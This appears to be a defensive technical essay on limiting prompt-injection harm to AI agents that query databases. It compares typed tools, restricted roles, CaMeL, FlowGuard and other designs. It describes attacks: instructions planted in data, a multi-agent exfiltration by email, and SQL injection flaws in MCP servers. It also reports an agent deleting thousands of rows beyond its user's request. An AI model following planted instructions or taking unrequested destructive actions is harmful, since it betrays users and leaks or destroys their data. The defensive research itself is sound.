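Betts and colleagues at Cursor found that their agent kept repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked. They changed the tool's output to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. The agent then recovered from blocked commands much more often, and its benchmark results improved significantly. They also report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, because commands inside the sandbox don't need approval.

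## Designs that narrow or replace the text field

A developer can replace the text field with typed tools, or narrow it by limiting what the model's text can act on or when the model may write it. Sandboxes and approval prompts leave the field unchanged, so the model can still write any command or query.

### One question, three designs

Suppose a manager at the invented shop asks an agent for "the five best-selling products last quarter". The three designs below are untested illustrations.

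The simplest design is a `run_sql(query)` tool that runs with the website's database role, which can read all 40 tables and change 12 of them. The model writes a query that joins the orders to the products, adds up the quantities and keeps the top five.

Alternatively, an administrator could create a view called `product_sales`, with one row per product per quarter showing the product's name, units sold and revenue. The agent keeps `run_sql`, but its role can read only this view. By default, PostgreSQL reads the tables behind a view with the permissions of the view's owner, so the agent's role needs no access to orders or customers.

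The typed design is `top_products(quarter, count)`. The developer writes the query, and the code accepts any of the last 12 quarters and a count from 1 to 50. The model can make only 600 different calls (12 × 50), each returning a list of best sellers.

Suppose a supplier has hidden an instruction in the name of a popular product. All three designs return that name to the model, so in any of them the instruction could make the agent give the manager a false answer. The designs differ in what else the instruction could make the agent do.

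| | Free SQL, website's role | Free SQL, one view | `top_products` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the instruction could add | Read any table, change 12 | Read every sales figure, run slow queries | Request another quarter or a longer list |
| Five best sellers last quarter? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which products sold worst? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do buyers of the best sellers come back? | Yes | No | No |

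Restricting the database role removes most of the danger, and the manager loses only the answers that require data on customers or individual orders. The typed tool removes risks that remain whenever the agent can write free-form SQL, such as a query that exploits a memory error in the database engine, but the manager can't use it to find out which products to stop selling.

### Microsoft's comparison of database servers

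Microsoft's *Building MCP servers for your database*, published on August 12, 2026, covers the trade-off between flexibility and safety. *Building safe MCP servers for your PostgreSQL database* (Fox, 2026) illustrates the range of designs with a small database of bee sightings.

In the most flexible designs, the agent looks up the database's structure and can then run any SQL. This can be dangerous even without an attacker. In Fox's example, a user asks how many sightings still need identification and adds that they might want to delete those, and the agent deletes thousands of rows.

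In Fox's read-only version, the server parses the query, accepts only a single SELECT statement, stops it after 30 seconds and returns at most 100 rows. It also makes transactions read-only by default and connects under a role that can only read. Fox recommends keeping all these limits in case an operator misconfigures the role.

The sample role can still read every table in the schema and, contrary to Fox's account, end other connections that use the same role.

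Typed tools with fixed queries are among the strictest designs. When a user asked about carpenter bees around Berkeley, the agent used one tool to find the matching species and another to search for sightings near the city. A few typed tools can therefore answer questions the developer didn't list individually, if their results can be combined. Fox nevertheless calls it a "massive drawback" that the agent can answer only the kinds of question the developer anticipated, and suggests a feedback tool for requesting missing features. That tool would also have a text field, but no interpreter would run its contents.

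For deletions, Fox uses an MCP feature that lets a server ask the user to fill in a form. The tool looks up the sighting, shows its number, species and date, and deletes it only if the user confirms. This request is easier to judge than a shell command because the developer's code describes the one record that would be deleted.

Fox recommends free SQL for internal prototypes, read-only SQL for data analysis, and fixed queries for production systems and anything the public uses. Fox adds that anyone who needs a complete guarantee against dangerous queries should not expose SQL at all.

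Another option is to let the model describe the data it wants and have ordinary code write the SQL. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server works this way and always builds the same query from the same request. According to Microsoft's documentation, this removes the risk of having a model write SQL. It does prevent malformed or unexpected queries. The server can't create or alter tables, but it can read and change rows and run stored procedures, so a hijacked agent could still request any deletion that the server's configuration permits.

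### Writing the query before reading the data

A developer can let the model write free-form SQL but restrict when it does so. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their design patterns on the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any harmful action. In their design for a SQL agent, the model finishes writing the SQL before it can read any database content.

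1. The model reads the user's question and writes a SQL query, along with Python code to analyse the result.
2. The database runs the query.
3. The Python code turns the rows into figures or a chart.
4. The user receives the output without a model having read the rows.

Text planted in a row can't influence the query or the code, because the model has already written both. No model reads the rows afterwards, unlike in LangChain's SQL chain, so the text can't falsify a written answer either.

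The agent can no longer use its results to correct its queries. Suppose the shop's older orders have the status "complete" and its newer ones "fulfilled". A model that never sees these values might count only the complete orders and miss half the sales. An ordinary agent could notice the low total, look at the data and fix the query. A developer could add a model to judge whether the answer is good enough, but planted text may be able to reach that model.

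Summers and colleagues object that such design patterns restrict agents to predefined queries. That is true of the action-selector pattern, in which the model picks from a developer's list of actions and never sees their results, but the SQL agent's model writes a new query for every question. An analyst can also read the chart and ask a follow-up question, so a person replaces the missing feedback loop.

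The Python code still needs a sandbox because the design protects against planted data but not against a hostile user, who can ask for code that sends files to another server. The model may write it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend running the code in its own environment with only the connections it needs. They add that a sandbox doesn't stop the code from charting data the user shouldn't see. The database role has to withhold that data from the query.

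### CaMeL's two models

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also has a model plan the work before it can read untrusted data, but lets a second model read that data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains how it tracks each piece of data.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the untrusted data.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
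3. When the plan requires something from untrusted text, such as a summary, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the result in a variable that the privileged model can refer to but not read.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

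In the Supabase demonstration, a developer asked for the latest support tickets. Under CaMeL, the plan would query `support_messages` but not `integration_tokens`. The planted message could distort a summary, but it couldn't add another query because the plan would be written before the message was read.

The policies deal with attacks that leave the plan intact. If the plan is to email a report to an address found in a ticket, an attacker can supply their own address. A policy can then block the email because the attacker isn't among the report's permitted readers.

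CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so its fixed plan doesn't help when the attackers are a public chatbot's own users. If a visitor asks for another customer's orders, the privileged model may write a plan that fetches them, and only a policy or the database's permissions can stop it.

Researchers have mostly measured CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks in which some of the data contains injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that in the original evaluation CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a less favourable result for task performance. Its own design, ELBA, lets a model that has read untrusted text continue to use tools, within limits set by the data's labels. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies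 enforced and about 15% more without them. The comparison covers only one group of tasks, but it suggests that much of CaMeL's shortfall comes from its policies rather than from planning in advance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extends AgentDojo to multi-agent systems and uses it to test CaMeL with five models. The tests ran with CaMeL's policies switched off, so the results measure only the protection from the fixed plan.

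| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with trust labels passed between agents | 0.0% |

The 0.2% figure understates what a determined attacker could do, because Peters-Gill and colleagues also built an attack designed to get past the separate protections. In that attack, a user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A SQL agent fetched the data, which included a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to a notification agent. The first two agents each followed their plans correctly. But the notification agent received the summary as part of its own instructions, so its privileged model read the planted text and added an email that sent the data to the attacker.

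One remedy sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Agents complete fewer tasks this way, though the loss is modest with the strongest models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also repeated Naik and colleagues' attack, in which text in a public table made a SQL agent read a private one. All five attempts failed against agents running CaMeL. This is weak evidence, since an unprotected agent that leaked on one question in nine would still get through five questions without a leak about 55% of the time. A better reason to expect protection is that the agent decides which tables to query before it reads the planted text.

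### Rules on where data may flow

CaMeL tracks data inside the agent. Summers and colleagues propose tracking it in the database instead, so that one set of rules covers every agent that uses the database and analysts can still write any query. They call this approach data flow control, and FlowGuard is their early version for databases.

An ordinary permission determines whether a role may read a table. A data-flow rule determines which rows may contribute to a result. In the best-seller query, for example, each line of the answer depends on one product row and perhaps thousands of order rows. If Q(D) is the result of query Q on database D, a simple rule against prompt injection is:

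for every output row o in Q(D), every input row that contributes to o must be marked as sanitised.

Each table has a column that records whether a row has been sanitised. Rows that users or agents write start as unsanitised, and this changes only after a check, such as human review. Before the model sees a query result, the database removes every line that draws on an unsanitised row.

Summers and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is strict. If a supplier wrote the listing for the shop's best-selling product and nobody has checked it, the product disappears from the ranking and the sixth-best seller may appear to be fifth. FlowGuard can cancel the whole query instead, which would at least make the problem visible. The protection also depends on the check that marks rows as sanitised. If that check is an automatic filter, an attacker can look for wording that gets past it, as with any other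 injection detector.

Other rules protect privacy, such as one that removes any line of a public report that draws on fewer than three people. That rule would hide the total for a region with a single taxpayer, but it wouldn't stop the subtraction attack that Wang and colleagues described. The total for all regions and the total without that region each draw on many people, so both would pass.

*Data Flow Control* (2026), a later paper on the idea, adds rules that table permissions can't easily express. For example, a rule can forbid one customer's records from contributing to the output of an agent serving another customer, or forbid untrusted data from flowing into production tables.

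Like LangShield, FlowGuard enforces its rules by rewriting each query, but it adds a check on the rows that contribute to the query's answer. Another way to check them is to record where every value came from. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that this can slow a query more than 10,000-fold, while rewriting adds almost no time to the queries in TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. The result held on five engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server. The first test by Summers and colleagues had covered only some of the queries and a single simple rule.

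These rules were designed for single queries, but an agent may read a row in one step and act on it several steps later. *Environment Steering* (2026) extends the rules to an agent's actions. When the system blocks an action, it returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else. The checks on data flow don't depend on a model, but a rule can use a model to judge what text means, and that judgement can be wrong.

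### Flaws in typed tools

A typed tool is still unsafe if the code behind it mishandles its input. AnythingLLM, an open-source application for chatting with documents and databases, had a tool that took a table's name and returned a list of its columns. Srivastava's *I Found a SQL Injection in an AI Agent* describes how the code pasted the name into a SQL query (CVE-2026-32628). A user could supply SQL as the table name, and the model might pass it to the tool. In Srivastava's tests on invented data, the tool returned card numbers from another table and let the attacker write to the database.

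AnythingLLM's developers fixed the flaw in March 2026. They rated it 7.7 out of 10, lower than Srivastava had, because an attacker needed a model that would pass on the SQL and, on a shared installation, an account. Srivastava calls the fix a textbook parameterised query. That works directly for PostgreSQL and SQL Server, where the code compared the table name with entries in a list of tables. The MySQL code used the name to refer to the table itself. A placeholder can't stand in for a table name used that way, so MySQL needed a different query or a check against the real table names.

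The flaw added little to what an attacker could already do, because AnythingLLM also had a tool that ran any SQL the model wrote. That tool's read-only restriction existed only in the description given to the model. But an operator reviewing the two tools might have worried about the query tool and assumed that the column-listing tool was harmless.

Anthropic's reference MCP server for SQLite, a small database engine, also pasted input into SQL, according to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*. In Trend Micro's example, a support system puts text from a customer's ticket into a SQL command. The attacker's text ends that command early and creates a second ticket that contains a prompt injection. This ticket is already marked as open, so it skips the screening of new tickets. When a support agent reads it, the agent follows the injected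 instructions and emails customer data to the attacker.

Anthropic archived the server in May 2025, before Trend Micro reported the flaw, and declined to fix it because the server was a demonstration. By then, developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times, though nobody knows how many copies run on real data.

The server provides only partial evidence about typed tools. Trend Micro advises developers to check table names against an allowlist, which would help where a tool accepts a table name. But its sample patch is for a tool that accepts a whole query. The patch adds a separate field for values, and the model still writes the SQL.

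Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and described flaws in three.

| Server | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | Pasted the database's name into SQL unchecked | Fixed in December 2025 |
| Apache Pinot | Accepted SELECT queries over the network without a login | Added an optional login in October 2025 |
| Alibaba RDS | Disclosed table structures without a login | Declined to fix |

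The Doris tool took five arguments, including a free-text SQL query and the name of the database to run it on. The server checked the query but not the name, then put the name in front of the query and ran both. The developers had evidently recognised the danger of the free-text query but overlooked the danger of the database name.

Alibaba's tool has a different weakness, which shows that narrow arguments don't replace a login. The tool searches table descriptions for those that best match a question. Anyone who can reach the server over the network can learn how the database is organised by using the tool as intended, without injecting SQL.

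Three flawed servers out of 300 don't establish how common such flaws are, though Akamai calls them representative of a broader problem. The count is a weak guide because Akamai describes selected findings and an automated search can miss other flaws.

Even with these flaws, typed tools are easier to secure than `run_sql`, which is meant to run whatever SQL the model writes. A developer can fix a pasted argument completely, and a reviewer can confirm the fix by reading a few lines.

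### Harmful uses of permitted actions

An attacker may not need a flaw if the tool's normal action is useful to them. Suppose the shop adds `refund_order(order_id)`, which runs a correct prepared statement. A planted instruction can't make this tool read the customers table, but it can make it refund the attacker's order.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a booking assistant that reads hotel descriptions. A hotel could add an instruction to its description to choose the expensive suite even if the user asked for an ordinary room. If the assistant followed the instruction, the booking tool would book the suite without malfunctioning.

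Actions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. In another of their examples, an assistant can only search for and move files, but planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Fixing the list of actions in advance doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the actions on the list.

The tool's own code can block many such misuses. It can take the customer's identity from the login instead of from the model, refuse to refund an order twice, and require a person's approval for refunds above a certain amount. A developer can write such rules for `refund_order` because its purpose is clear, but they would be much harder to write for `run_sql`, where a refund may look like any other change to a row.

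### Work that no fixed list covers

An analyst investigating a fall in sales may look at prices, then deliveries, then the weather, with each result suggesting the next query. A developer could add a typed tool for each query, but only after someone had thought of it.

In software work, typed tools may not narrow what an agent can do. Suppose a coding agent has no shell, only `write_file(path, text)` and `run_tests()`. The second tool takes no arguments, but it runs whatever code is in the project's test files, which the agent can write. Together, the two tools are almost as powerful as `exec(command)`. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply four of their six design patterns to an assistant that organises files, but only one to a software engineering agent. That pattern separates a privileged model from a quarantined one.

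*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) measured how much a strict rule would hinder coding agents. The rule blocked an agent from editing code or running tests as soon as it had read anything from outside the project. The evaluation used 12 attacks and 12 ordinary programming tasks, each with five steps.

| | Blocked by the rule |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 12 of 12 |
| Ordinary tasks | 10 of 12 |

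All ten blocked tasks began with outside text, such as a bug report, a crash log or a contributor's proposed change. The two that weren't blocked only reorganised code already in the project. The researchers scripted these tasks, so the 83% isn't an estimate for real projects, where the share of work that starts from outside text will vary. But the test shows why the rule doesn't suit coding agents well, since fixing a bug normally means reading a report and then changing the code.

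A developer who rejects such a lock has to accept some risk from the text the agent reads. No injection succeeded in the test of Claude Code's auto mode. Willison (2026) hopes that Anthropic has solved the problem but remains doubtful, having predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents for 2026. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a shell that tracks where data comes from, cites a 2026 post titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Its design keeps the shell and adds data-flow controls, much as Summers and colleagues do for SQL.
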